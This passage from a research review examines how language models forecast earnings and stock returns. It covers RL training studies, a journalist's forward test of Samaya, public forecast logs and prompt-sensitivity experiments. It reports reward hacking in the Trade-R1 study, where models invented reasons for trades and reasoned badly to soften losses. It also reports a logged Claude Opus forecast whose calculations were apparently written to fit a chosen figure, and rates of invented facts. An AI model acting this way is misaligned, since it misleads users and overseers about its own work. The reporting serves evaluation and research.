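| ReMax, seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40 percent of the gap between the original model and Polymarket, but Polymarket's prices remained clearly more accurate. The trained model also beat o1, but that means little now because o1 dates from 2024. The comparison with Polymarket is more relevant to earnings because a market price, like the analysts' consensus, combines many people's forecasts.

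The model's forecasts still added information to the market's prices. In a betting simulation that charged an extra cent per share for costs, the model made $52 on stakes of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40 and 60 percent, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were close to 0 or 100 percent, betting against the market did no better than chance. As with analysts and machines, adding a less accurate forecast to a more accurate one can improve the result.

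*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis by Amit Arnold Levy (2025), tested how much noisy outcomes slow learning. Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. One model's reward depended on the true answer, and another's depended on a weighted coin flip, so a problem with the answer 60 had a target of 100 with 60 percent probability and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the model trained on true answers solved about 75 percent of problems and the one trained on coin flips about 65 percent. A model rewarded only for using the right format solved about 67 percent, so at this small scale training on coin flips was usually worse than giving no feedback on the answers.

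Training on the outcomes of real questions also failed, with the models settling on an answer of 50 percent to everything. Amit Levy then used current Polymarket prices as the target, with 512 heavily traded questions. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters reduced its cross-entropy, a measure of disagreement with the market price, from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But he never scored these forecasts against what happened. The equivalent for earnings would be to train on analysts' consensus forecasts. That would give a smoother signal, but the model would learn to imitate the analysts, including their habit of forecasting too low just before results.

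In a note added in October 2026, he writes that his experiments used GRPO with the division and that this weakens his results on outcomes. Turtel and colleagues' model did learn from outcomes, using about twenty times as many questions as the coin-flip test had examples. Noise seems to make learning slow and fragile without preventing it.

### Stock returns

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a task closer to an analyst's work. For one of 500 large American companies, the model uses tools to retrieve prices, indicators and news available up to a decision date. It then forecasts the return on the company's shares over one to 126 trading days. Training used 3,807 tasks from 2011 to 2023, and the test used 396 from May 2025 to June 2026.

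A forecast in the wrong direction scores zero. For a predicted return *p* in the right direction and an actual return *y*, the score is

100 × 2 × min(|*p*|, |*y*|) / (|*p*| + |*y*|).

Predicting 3 percent when the shares rise 5 percent earns 75 points, while predicting 0.5 percent earns only 18.

The researchers began with supervised training on example investigations written by a teacher model that knew the outcomes. They kept 3,631 of 4,420 examples, discarding those that used future information or poor reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, with the score as the main reward. The momentum rule in the table is a simple baseline that extrapolates recent price trends.

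| Forecaster | Direction correct (percent) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.2 | 45.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 81.6 | 52.4 |
| 8-billion model, untrained | 65.1 | 24.0 |
| … after supervised training | 68.4 | 40.7 |
| … after reinforcement learning | 72.1 | 47.0 |
| 30-billion model, untrained | 67.9 | 27.4 |
| … after supervised training | 72.4 | 46.3 |
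| … after reinforcement learning | 78.3 | 54.7 |

Supervised training added 16.7 points to the smaller model's score and 18.9 to the larger one's. Reinforcement learning then added another 6.3 and 8.4 points, respectively. Without supervised training first, reinforcement learning left the smaller model at 25.3, barely above where it started.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. Starting from 40.7, GRPO reached only 41.4 after 50 rounds, while PPO reached 47.0 with a critic that estimates the value of each turn of an investigation. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety among the attempts that GRPO averages to get a baseline. In one attempt the model may check two prices and answer, while in another it reads news for thirty turns, so the average is a poor baseline for either. PPO reached 43.6 with a critic that made one estimate for the whole investigation, and 46.4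 with one that made an estimate for every token (a word or part of a word). The per-token critic raised the training cost by 80 percent, compared with 10 percent for the per-turn critic.

Long investigations also exceeded the 32,000 tokens that the model could hold at once, so the researchers let it replace parts of its history with summaries and penalised it for running close to the limit. Without the summaries, the smaller model reached only 42.1.

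Part of the improvement came from looking at more evidence, but more of it came from interpreting the evidence better. The smaller model's median number of tool calls rose from 4 to 17, and it made more calls on hard tasks than on easy ones. When the untrained model received the evidence that the trained model had collected, its score rose from 23 to 31. When the trained model interpreted the same evidence, the score rose another 13 points, to 44.

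These high scores depend on how the researchers chose the tasks. The main test included a task only if the evidence available at the time supported the price move that followed, a judgment that required knowing the outcome. This selection removes surprises, the main reason share prices are hard to forecast, and explains how a model could get the direction right 80 percent of the time. In the last test period, March to June 2026, only 130 of 412 candidate tasks passed. Guo and colleagues also give scores for all 412, and the last column is calculated from these.

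| Forecaster | 130 selected tasks | All 412 tasks | 282 rejected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30-billion model | 54.2 | 35.2 | 26.4 |
| Momentum rule | 42.5 | 28.3 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.6 | 26.6 | 21.0 |
| Trained 8-billion model | 46.5 | 25.9 | 16.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2 | 25.3 | 20.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.1 | 19.3 | 15.2 |

The larger trained model still leads on the full set, about 7 points ahead of momentum, while the smaller one falls behind momentum. A score in the high twenties may not require much knowledge of individual companies. When the researchers shuffled the smaller model's forecasts among main-test tasks with the same horizon, they still scored 28.3. The larger model's result is encouraging, but it covers only four months of one market and doesn't account for trading costs.

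The frontier models were too optimistic. They predicted gains in about 70 percent of tasks in the main test, while only 51 percent of the shares rose. Training lowered the smaller model's rate of predicted gains from 76 percent to 55 percent, and the larger model's from 72 to 54. Between the first and last test periods, the frontier models' scores fell by roughly 15 to 45 points, while the trained models' scores fell by only 2 or 3. Look-ahead bias may explain some of the frontier models' decline. GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 came out between June and August 2026, after most of the test's decision dates, so they may have learned some of the earlier outcomes in training. The trained models build on Qwen3, which was released just before the test began.

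The frontier models' forecasts were also small, with a typical predicted move only 37 to 44 percent as large as the actual one. Training raised this ratio from 14 to 79 percent for the smaller model and from 18 to 86 percent for the larger. Small forecasts are often correct, although Guo and colleagues call them a weakness. If a share has a 55 percent chance of rising 5 percent and a 45 percent chance of falling 5 percent, its expected return is only 0.5 percent. Under their scoring rule, a forecast of 0.5 percent would score 10 points on average, and a forecast of 5 percent would score 55. The reward therefore encourages a model to predict the size of a typical move instead of the expected return.

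About four-fifths of the improvement came from better forecasts of the size of moves. Scaling alone doesn't explain this gain, since multiplying the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's forecasts by the best constant raised its score only from 24.0 to 31.6. After training, the model was also better at predicting which moves would be large. But some shares are consistently more volatile than others, so the size of a move is usually easier to predict than its direction. An investor who needs an expected value, for a share price or for EPS, would want a model trained with a different reward.

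### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied it in a model that picks Chinese shares from daily news. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with GRPO, and the basic reward was how much the chosen shares beat the market over the next ten trading days.

That reward raised the model's return over four months of later data from 32.6 to 37.6 percent, while the market rose 17.9 percent. But the model's explanations got worse. A separate language model scored how consistent the evidence, reasoning and chosen shares were with one another, and the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44. The rate of invented facts rose from 2 to 23 percent. Sun and colleagues think the model learned which shares had been rising during training and made up reasons for buying them.

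Multiplying the return by the reasoning score seems an obvious repair, but it created another loophole. If a trade loses 10 percent, a reasoning score of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.09, while a score of 0.2 gives only −0.02. The model could soften its losses by reasoning badly, and its reasoning scores were indeed lower on losing trades, 0.58 against 0.71 on profitable ones. The researchers replaced this with a reward that depends on the sign of the return *r*, where *s* is the reasoning score:

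*r* × (0.5 + *s*) for a gain, and *r* × (2 − *s*) for a loss.

The same bad trade now receives a penalty of 0.11 with good reasoning and 0.18 with poor reasoning. Reasoning scores rose to 0.97 with this reward, and the Chinese return stayed at 37.8 percent. The high reasoning score is less impressive because it was part of the reward.

All the trained versions did worse than the untrained model on American shares, which were not in their training data. The untrained model returned 16.9 percent, the improved-reward version 15.3 percent, and the return-only version 12.6 percent. Returns for the untrained model and the improved-reward version varied by about 4 percentage points between runs, so the gap between those two could be chance. Still, these results provide no evidence that training on one market helps in another.

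*RETuning* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported better results with a narrower reward. Its models predicted whether a Chinese share would open more than 3 percent up, more than 3 percent down or in between. The reward depended on the right answer, the right format and agreement between the predicted category and percentage. On an accuracy measure where random guessing scores 0.333, GRPO alone lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 0.348 to 0.338. Supervised training on 118 examples raised it to 0.372, and GRPO after that raised it to 0.420. Reinforcement learning contributed more than supervised training, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found. In both studies, however, the smaller model needed worked examples first.

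### Applying this to earnings

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a language model with reinforcement learning on reported EPS and compared it with analysts. Wang and colleagues used finance-specialised models as released, without training them on reported earnings. The startup Samaya's win rate against the consensus measures a finished product, so it doesn't show how much any one training method contributed.

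Two projects use financial text to predict share returns, with methods that could also suit earnings. Alex Kim, who worked on the GPT-4 direction test, used PPO to train Meta's LLaMA-2 to summarise what companies publish on the day they announce earnings. In Kim's pilot, described in *Optimal Narratives for Predicting Stock Returns*, the trained summaries contained more forward-looking information and supported a trading strategy with better risk-adjusted returns than the full documents did. In *Structuring News, Shaping Alpha*, a language model sorts news into categories, and a separate statistical model makes the forecast. The reward is how well the categories help to predict returns. An earnings version could use the language model only to read the text and leave the arithmetic to the statistical model.

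Rewards based on earnings should be less noisy than rewards based on share returns, and in that respect easier to learn from. A share price already reflects most of what investors know, so the return that follows is largely a surprise. EPS depends heavily on public information, such as last quarter's sales and the company's guidance. The consensus reflects the same information, though, so beating it could still be hard.

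Finding clean training data is harder. Decades of results exist, but a language model may have been trained on most of them. If it has memorized that Norbury Tools, the invented company with the flooded factory, earned $0.84, reinforcement learning will reward it for recalling that figure, which won't help it forecast next quarter's earnings. Training only on results announced after the model's knowledge cutoff avoids this problem. Three thousand companies would supply 12,000 results in a year, slightly more than the 10,000 real questions that Turtel and colleagues used, but these results would cover only four quarters of a single economy.

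Some of what worked for forecasting returns and events may carry over to earnings. Training reduced optimism about share prices, so it might also reduce the kind of optimism that analysts show in earnings forecasts a year or two ahead. For the coming quarter, a model would probably learn quickly to add a little to the consensus. A convincing test would therefore compare the model with the consensus plus a fixed correction, on every company in the sample. It would also report results for the supervised and reinforcement learning stages separately.

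The developer would also have to decide which EPS to reward. *AlphaBet* (2026), a project that trains forecasting agents with reinforcement learning, instructs its agents to first establish exactly what will settle the question, because a good forecast of the wrong quantity earns no reward. In July 2026, Alphabet reported GAAP EPS of $9.11, but some analysts calculated $2.85 without investment gains. If a group of forecasts ranged from $2.80 to $3.00, a reward based on the GAAP figure would give the greatest advantage to the highest forecast, while a reward based on the analysts' figure would favour one near the bottom of the range.

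## Forecasts recorded before results came out

A forward test, in which forecasters record their figures before companies report, rules out look-ahead bias, provided the record is complete and someone can confirm its date. Few people have run one on earnings. The most direct comparison with analysts is a journalist's experiment on fifty companies in autumn 2026, in which the machine beat the analysts on 40 companies and lost on 10.

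### The Fortune test of Samaya

In October 2026 Samaya, an AI startup whose clients include banks and hedge funds, told a *Fortune* editor that it could predict earnings more accurately than analysts. He asked for proof, as Roberts (2026) recounts in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*. In July Samaya AI (2026) had announced that its system outperformed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on investment tasks, but that result came from the company's own benchmark. Someone outside the company would score the earnings forecasts.

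*Fortune* and Samaya chose 50 big companies in ten sectors, all reporting between October 26 and November 5. At least a day before each company reported, Samaya supplied a forecast of either its EPS or its revenue. Roberts says this was the company's most important metric but doesn't say who chose it. The forecasts were recorded in a spreadsheet beside Bloomberg's analyst consensus, and the actual figures were added as they were released.

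Samaya's forecasts were more accurate for the first four companies, less accurate for the next two (S&P Global and PayPal), and more accurate for 36 of the remaining 44. Roberts gives all three figures for five companies. The last two columns are calculated from these figures and show each error as a percentage of the actual figure.

| Company and measure | Samaya | Consensus | Actual | Samaya's error | Consensus error |
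|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue | $34.52bn | $34.77bn | $34.31bn | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| UPS, adjusted EPS | $1.65 | $1.62 | $1.67 | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Palantir, revenue | $2.30bn | $2.18bn | $2.31bn | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Permian Resources, EPS | $0.69 | $0.625 | $0.69 | 0% | 9.4% |
| Yum Brands, EPS | $1.42 | $1.49 | $1.56 | 9.0% | 4.5% |

Samaya's most notable miss was on Yum Brands, which owns KFC and Taco Bell. Samaya also lost on Amazon's and Google's revenue, which fell short of expectations.

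Samaya's chief executive, Maithra Raghu, told Roberts that the consensus usually won on very big companies, which attract a lot of private research. Samaya's training data lacked most of that research because it came from public sources such as filings, news reports and interview transcripts. Her account fits the back-tests in which machines did relatively better on small companies, but ten losses are very few to generalise from, and Verizon and UPS are well known. Raghu expects to add analysts' notes to the training data, though she worries that the system would learn the analysts' attachment to consensus as well as their information.

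### Adding a constant to the consensus

If Samaya and the consensus had been equally likely to be closer on each company, the probability of 40 or more wins out of 50 would have been about one in 84,000. This is strong evidence against equal odds, but equal odds are the wrong baseline for judging Samaya's forecasts.

A fairer benchmark adds a small amount *d* to every consensus forecast. This is more accurate than the consensus whenever a company beats the consensus by more than *d*/2, which includes nearly every company that beats it at all if *d* is small enough. By October 23, when about a quarter of S&P 500 companies had reported, 83 percent had beaten their EPS forecasts but only 66 percent their revenue forecasts, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026). The EPS figure had risen to 84 percent by early November.

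Roberts identifies the measure for seven companies, revenue for four and EPS for three. If the whole sample was split roughly evenly between the two measures, the rule would have won about 75 percent of the time.

| Chance that the rule wins on each company | Chance of 40 or more wins in 50 |
|---|---|
| 50% (coin flip) | 0.001% |
| 66% (if every forecast were of revenue) | 2% |
| 75% (a roughly even mixture) | 26% |
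| 84% (if every forecast were of EPS) | 83% |

So a forecaster with no knowledge of any company would have had about a one-in-four chance of matching or beating Samaya's score. Samaya won on four of the five companies with published figures, and the rule would also have won on four, losing only on Verizon.

Still, there are signs that Samaya was doing something better than raising every consensus estimate. It correctly predicted that Verizon's revenue would come in below the consensus, which a rule that always adds could not have done. It also went below the consensus on Yum Brands, but was wrong.

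The size of the wins matters more than their number, because adding a constant to every consensus forecast can't produce both a high win rate and large improvements. Suppose the gap between actual EPS and the consensus follows a bell curve, with an average of 6.7 cents above the consensus and a standard deviation of 10 cents. Then 75 percent of companies beat the consensus. Adding one cent wins 73 percent of the time but barely improves any forecast. Adding the full 6.7 cents reduces the average squared error as far as a constant can, but it overshoots more often and wins only 63 percent of the time. At that rate, the chance of 40 or more wins in 50 forecasts is less than 1 percent.

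Roberts writes that most of Samaya's wins were by a considerable margin. If that holds across the spreadsheet, a single constant correction is a poor explanation of those wins. A correction fitted to each company, based on how far it has beaten the consensus in the past, might do better and still wouldn't require reading filings or transcripts.

### One earnings season

All of these probabilities treat the fifty results as independent, which they weren't. MarketWatch reported that oil companies contributed most to the quarter's positive surprises because crude prices had spiked during the war in Iran, and that semiconductor companies also did well. A system that accounted for the higher oil price before slower analysts did could have won on every energy company in the sample, including the oil and gas producer Permian Resources, for that one reason.

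If any two of *n* results have a correlation *ρ*, together they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, fifty companies count as about fourteen. The chance of a coin-flipper scoring 40 or more then rises from one in 84,000 to about one in a hundred. That is still unlikely, but it no longer sounds like proof. The sample's spread over ten sectors helps, though it can't remove whatever affected the whole economy that autumn.

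Samaya helped choose the companies, and it was the one to approach *Fortune*, presumably after private tests had gone well. Both could make the result look better than it should, even if nobody cheated. A startup that knows its system struggles with banks may suggest fewer banks, and startups whose systems do badly in private tests are less likely to contact a journalist.

Publishing all fifty rows of the spreadsheet would be the easiest way to learn more. Companies that missed the consensus are the most informative, because adding a fixed amount to the consensus makes the forecast worse for every one of them. If Samaya's forecasts were closer than the consensus for most of those companies too, they contained information about individual companies. Readers could also check whether Samaya's average error was lower than that of the consensus plus a correction estimated from earlier quarters.

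After that, the test needs repeating with a fixed measure, on either every company in an index or a random sample. It would need about 440 independent results to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 80 percent from one of 75 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Correlated results would raise that number, so a single quarter of the S&P 500 might not be enough.

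A tougher benchmark than the consensus would also help. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses contracts that pay one dollar if a company's earnings exceed the consensus, and converts their prices into an earnings forecast. In a simplified version, suppose the consensus is $2.00 per share, surprises follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cents, and the contract costs 84 cents. That price implies an 84 percent chance of a beat, which puts expected earnings about one standard deviation above the consensus, at $2.05. Traders in these contracts know that companies tend to beat the consensus, so the price should already reflect that tendency. A system whose forecasts were regularly closer to actual earnings than the market's would be capturing something traders had missed.

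### Explaining price moves as they happen

*Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* (Koijen and Levy, 2026) describes a far larger live test, which covered 1,849 earnings announcements according to *Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs* (LeCompte, 2026). The models read the transcript of a call in which executives discussed results that were already out, and had to predict how the share price would react. The test therefore did not measure whether AI can forecast earnings.

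The score is *R*², the share of the variation in price moves that the predictions account for:

*R*² = 1 − (variance of the unexplained part) / (variance of the price moves).

| Explanation | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Earnings surprise alone | about 5% |
| Standard measures from decades of research | about 8% |
| Language models reading a summary of the call | 11–15% |
| Language models reading the full transcript | 11–16% |
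| Best model, with a rulebook learned from past errors | about 17% |

The summaries were about 28 times shorter than the transcripts but kept nearly all the useful information. The best-performing model varied by industry.

Tripling the share explained is a large step for research but a smaller one in practice. An *R*² of 17 percent means that the typical error in predicting a price move is 9 percent smaller than it would be with no information. The earnings surprise reduces that error by about 2.5 percent.

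The rulebook came from a method that learns from outcomes, as reinforcement learning does, but changes the model's written instructions instead of its parameters. After a batch of predictions, the system examines its successes and mistakes and adds rules to its prompt. Under one rule, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or its rivals could follow, if a company that isn't yet profitable grows revenue by more than 30 percent but doesn't narrow its losses, the model should predict a poor reaction, between 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale where about 0.5 is neutral. An analyst can read and dispute such a rule, which isn't possible with a change to a few billion parameters.

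Another method, which rewrote the prompt as a whole, cut the models' squared error by about 30 percent in training, but *R*² hardly improved. The models' predictions had been too optimistic overall, and the error fell mostly because the method taught them that good news is usually "priced in" already. Lowering every prediction, like adding a constant to the consensus, doesn't help to tell one company from another.

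Koijen and Levy also give a reason for live tests besides memorised results. Even a model trained only on text from before 2015 would be an anachronism in a back-test for that year, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not become public until 2017. If investors had owned such a model in 2015, they would have traded on its output and changed prices. A back-test can therefore show a profit that nobody could have earned. The argument is weaker for EPS, since a company's sales don't change when a fund forecasts them better.

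A large part of analysts' work on results days is reading a call quickly and judging whether it is good news, which an EPS contest doesn't measure. But the 5 and 8 percent in the table are scores for statistical measures, not for analysts who heard the same calls. The researchers have since partnered with the trading firm Optiver and opened the test to anyone. In July 2026 they reported that more than 200 people had joined and over 40 systems were making predictions.

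### Public forecast logs

A project called Wall Street Arena keeps a dated record of EPS and revenue forecasts. Its software computes a hash of each forecast, a short string of characters that would change if someone later edited the forecast from $2.68 to $2.84. The project keeps the log in Git, which tracks changes to files. This makes quiet edits easy to spot, but it doesn't fully prove when a forecast was made, because Git accepts whatever date the author's computer supplies. The log is convincing only if GitHub or another outside party held a copy before the company reported.

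Wall Street Arena's *Forecast Audit Log* (2025) for December 28 contains 111 forecasts for 17 stocks, including two by Claude Opus for Apple's holiday quarter. Both give EPS of $2.68, three cents above the $2.65 consensus that the model received with its data. Neither worksheet supports that figure. In one, the model divides $42.4 billion of profit by 14.92 billion shares, gets $2.84, and then records $2.68. In the other, it divides $42.08 billion by the same number of shares and writes $2.68, when the answer is $2.82. The written explanation describes a "modest beat" and attributes most of it to share buybacks. It looks very much as though the model chose a figure slightly above the consensus and then wrote the calculation to fit.

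The worksheets also estimate sales of the iPhone 16, although Apple had been selling the iPhone 17 since September. In a forward test, a model's training data is out of date, so it may base its forecast on last year's business unless it searches for recent news and uses it.

Eleven days later, Wall Street Arena's *Forecast Audit Log* (2026) for January 8 listed Claude Opus's forecast as $2.58, now below the consensus, and that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro as $2.96. Both models cited record revenue at Foxconn, which assembles iPhones. Gemini treated it as confirmation of booming iPhone sales and gave its confidence as 92 percent. Claude attributed nearly all of the record revenue to AI servers and concluded that iPhone sales were weak.

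Readers can spot bad reasoning in a log like this straight away, but measuring accuracy with it requires rules that are easy to neglect. On December 28 there were more than six entries per stock, so anyone allowed to choose afterwards which one counts could usually find one close to the result. Evaluators have to decide in advance whether the official forecast is the first, the last or the average, and they have to score every company, including those for which the system produced nonsense.

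Human forecasters have a similar record. *Market Pulse Challenge* (2025), a forecasting tournament, collected crowd predictions of revenue and EPS for Apple, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD as probability distributions instead of single numbers. The organisers reported that second-quarter results fell in the ranges the crowd had considered most likely. This is only mildly encouraging with four companies, but the format is worth copying because ranges show whether a system is less confident when its forecasts are less reliable.

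### Live benchmarks and a cautionary comparison

Researchers have begun to automate this kind of record-keeping. *FinDeepForecast* (2026) is a live system that writes new forecasting questions every week, sends them to AI models and checks the answers when the results come out. The questions cover regularly reported numbers and one-off events, for companies and whole economies. The 13 systems in its first evaluation had particular trouble making precise forecasts of the regularly reported numbers, a category that includes EPS. That makes Samaya's result more surprising, though a product built for finance may well do better than general research agents.

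Generating the forecasts afterwards is much more convenient, but it makes it harder to rule out that the results influenced them. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. Researchers at JPMorgan Chase took 100 professional reports on 25 large American companies, written before results in the first two quarters of fiscal 2025. They had four AI research agents, from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity, write matching reports. The agents worked after the professional reports had appeared, and in some cases after the results had too. The researchers instructed them to use only sources from before the original report's date.

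The agents followed this rule in nearly all their citations. But they may have seen pages they didn't cite while searching the web, so this can't count as a forward test. Any leaked information should have helped the agents, yet they still did worse than one of the two research firms on most measures. Each error below is the gap between the forecast and the actual figure, divided by the average of the two.

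| Measure | Research firm | Four AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.6% | 18.7–24.7% |
| Net income | 7.4% | 14.3–21.6% |
| EPS | 27.6% | 27.2–39.1% |

The EPS row is odd because the number of shares rarely changes much in a year, so the firm's error should have been similar in the last two rows. Some of the comparisons may have mixed GAAP with adjusted EPS, or the rows may cover different companies. The revenue and net income figures are more reliable, and on both, the analysts were clearly more accurate than agents running on 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

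*FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark from November, tests AI research systems on company figures that are still undisclosed on the forecast date and on similar tasks about earlier periods. It then compares the two sets of scores, which could connect these live results to the much larger body of back-tests. If the systems that do best on old quarters also do best on new ones, a back-test can at least help to choose between models, even when its scores are too high.

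## Controlled experiments on what sways a model's forecast

Samaya's win rate doesn't show which information produced its forecasts. With real announcements, it is hard to tell what influenced any model's forecast, because good results tend to come with cheerful executives and a rising share price. An experimenter can separate these influences by writing the announcements herself and changing one part at a time.

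### Tone, momentum and the earnings surprise

Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, gave 2,016 prompts to each of six small open models. Her invented announcements had three parts that she could reverse independently:

- The share price had risen or fallen by 3 to 12 percent over the previous 20 days.
- A comment was upbeat or gloomy, such as "I feel optimistic about this announcement". The prompt explained that it added no facts.
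- The reported EPS was above or below the consensus. Khaybullina kept the EPS fixed and changed the consensus.

The models had to predict whether the shares would react positively or negatively the next day, so the experiment tests how they use an earnings surprise and not how well they forecast EPS. Khaybullina scored each prediction as

*q* = P(positive) / (P(positive) + P(negative)),

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average score was when an input was favourable than when it was unfavourable. The last column comes from a separate test that asked only whether EPS had beaten or missed the consensus.

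| Model | Momentum | Tone | Surprise | Beat or miss identified (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 55 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.6 | 30.4 | −0.2 | 64 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6.3 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 51 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.8 | 45.0 | 6.6 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 9.8 | 86.8 | 96 |

Tone changed the answer more than the surprise did in five of the six models, although nothing changed TinyLlama's answer much. The four smallest models identified beats and misses little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they could hardly have used the surprise in their answers. Phi-3.5-mini's result is more worrying because it usually identified the surprise correctly but still responded about seven times as strongly to the tone as to the surprise.

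All six models have fewer than 8 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. In the Qwen family, the surprise had no clear effect at 1.5 billion parameters but dominated at 7 billion. The experiment therefore can't show that today's leading models favour tone over numbers.

Qwen2.5-7B's strong response isn't obviously right either. Real earnings surprises explain about 5 percent of the variation in same-day price moves. If surprises and price moves both follow a bell curve, a positive reaction should be only about 14 percentage points more likely after a beat than after a miss. Khaybullina's announcements contained no other news, which justifies a stronger response, but even a 2 percent surprise moved the model's forecast by 80 points.

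In her control tests, swapping which of the letters A and B meant "positive" reversed TinyLlama's prediction in 83 percent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B's in 2 percent. Changing the colour of an office, an irrelevant detail, shifted the four smallest models' predictions more than the earnings surprise did. A developer can check any forecasting system in the same way, by making similarly irrelevant changes to an earnings prompt and counting how often the forecast changes.

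### Seven models reading the same calls

Larger models can compare two numbers, but they often differ from each other in how they interpret a text. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba the same instructions for scoring executives' answers to analysts on qualities such as sentiment, clarity and political risk. The answers came from 1,946 earnings calls that S&P 500 companies held in 2024.

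The average rank correlation between two models was only 0.52 across thirteen measures, with 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity. About a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another third came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the rest came from models reacting differently to particular calls.

In a November 2024 call, executives of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the call's political risk at 0.75, while Alibaba's scored it at zero, even though its explanation also mentioned tariffs. Both models had found the relevant passage, but only OpenAI's classified tariffs as a political risk.

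More precise instructions didn't solve the problem. The models agreed least, with a correlation of 0.23, when they had to count specific items such as names, dates and sums of money and divide by the number of words. Their word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true figure to more than double it. Using the true word count raised the correlation to 0.47, which is a good reason to do the counting with ordinary code.

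Boustanifar and Mansouri also checked whether disagreement between models identified calls that people found hard to interpret. This disagreement did not predict the later spread of analysts' forecasts, the size of their errors, trading volume or share-price volatility. These results therefore give investors no reason to treat a wide spread of model scores as a sign that a company's earnings are uncertain.

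Averaging several models helps. If any two have a correlation *r*, the reliability of an average of *n* models is roughly

*n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

With seven models and a correlation of 0.52, the reliability of the average ranking is 0.88. A value of 1 would mean that another seven models would rank the calls identically. In the study, averaging all seven models produced reliable rankings for ten of the thirteen measures but reliable score levels for only five. An average may therefore show which of two companies sounds more confident without giving a forecaster a sound basis for raising an EPS estimate by three cents.

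The models were inexpensive ones available in November 2025. Newer, stronger models disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained.

### Roles and summaries

Giving a model a role in its prompt can change how it interprets the evidence. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,575 company filings. Each model gave a neutral score from −1 to 1 that was supposed to ignore the role, and a separate score that could reflect it. The four roles with the strongest effects, which included short seller and risk manager, moved the neutral score by an average of 0.20. The effect ranged from 0.02 for one of Google's Gemma 4 models to 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B.

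Some of this happened because a model in the role of a short seller searched for different passages, but 69 percent of the effect remained when every role received the same passages. Describing the user as cautious, instead of telling the model to be a short seller, typically removed about three-quarters of that role's effect on the neutral score. The wording of questions also matters. *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (Tait and Pisaneschi, 2026), a report for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, found framing effects across nine OpenAI models, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026).

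Summaries can change a forecast even when they contain no false statements. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had GPT-5.4-mini summarise 300 management discussions and 297 earnings calls. Two other models judged whether each text was bullish, neutral or bearish. Their judgment changed in 6 to 7 percent of cases when they reread the original, but in 31.5 percent of the management discussions and 24.9 percent of the calls when they read the summary instead.

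The summaries of management discussions kept the headline results but dropped many of the caveats. Facts that put a result in context made up 25 percent of the original but only 9 percent of the summary. Suppose a retailer's sales rose 12 percent, but the quarter had an extra week. If the summary omits the extra week, a model may forecast continued 12 percent growth. Restoring the missing context returned 37 percent of the changed judgments to the original one, while adding other facts did so for 16 to 19 percent.

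Repeated sampling catches random changes in a model's forecast, but it can't restore a caveat missing from a summary. Asking GPT-5.4-mini to keep caveats and comparisons in its summaries of management discussions reduced the rate of forecast changes to 21.2 percent. Having an agent check two models' summaries against the original and choose one reduced it to 19.5 percent. That is still nearly three times the rate when the model rereads the same document, so giving it the whole document is better when practical.

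### Invented facts

If a company earned $2.00 a share last year and a model invents guidance for 5 percent growth, the model may forecast $2.10. That number looks reasonable, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the guidance was invented.

Estimates of how often models invent facts vary widely. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) found that, on annual-report data, 4.98 percent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's findings and 0.93 percent of GPT-5 Mini's contained facts that the data didn't support. For the older GPT-4o, *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that the evidence contradicted or failed to support 15 to 22 percent of claims, depending on the test. *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates that about 22 percent of answers from a working Korean financial service contained such errors.

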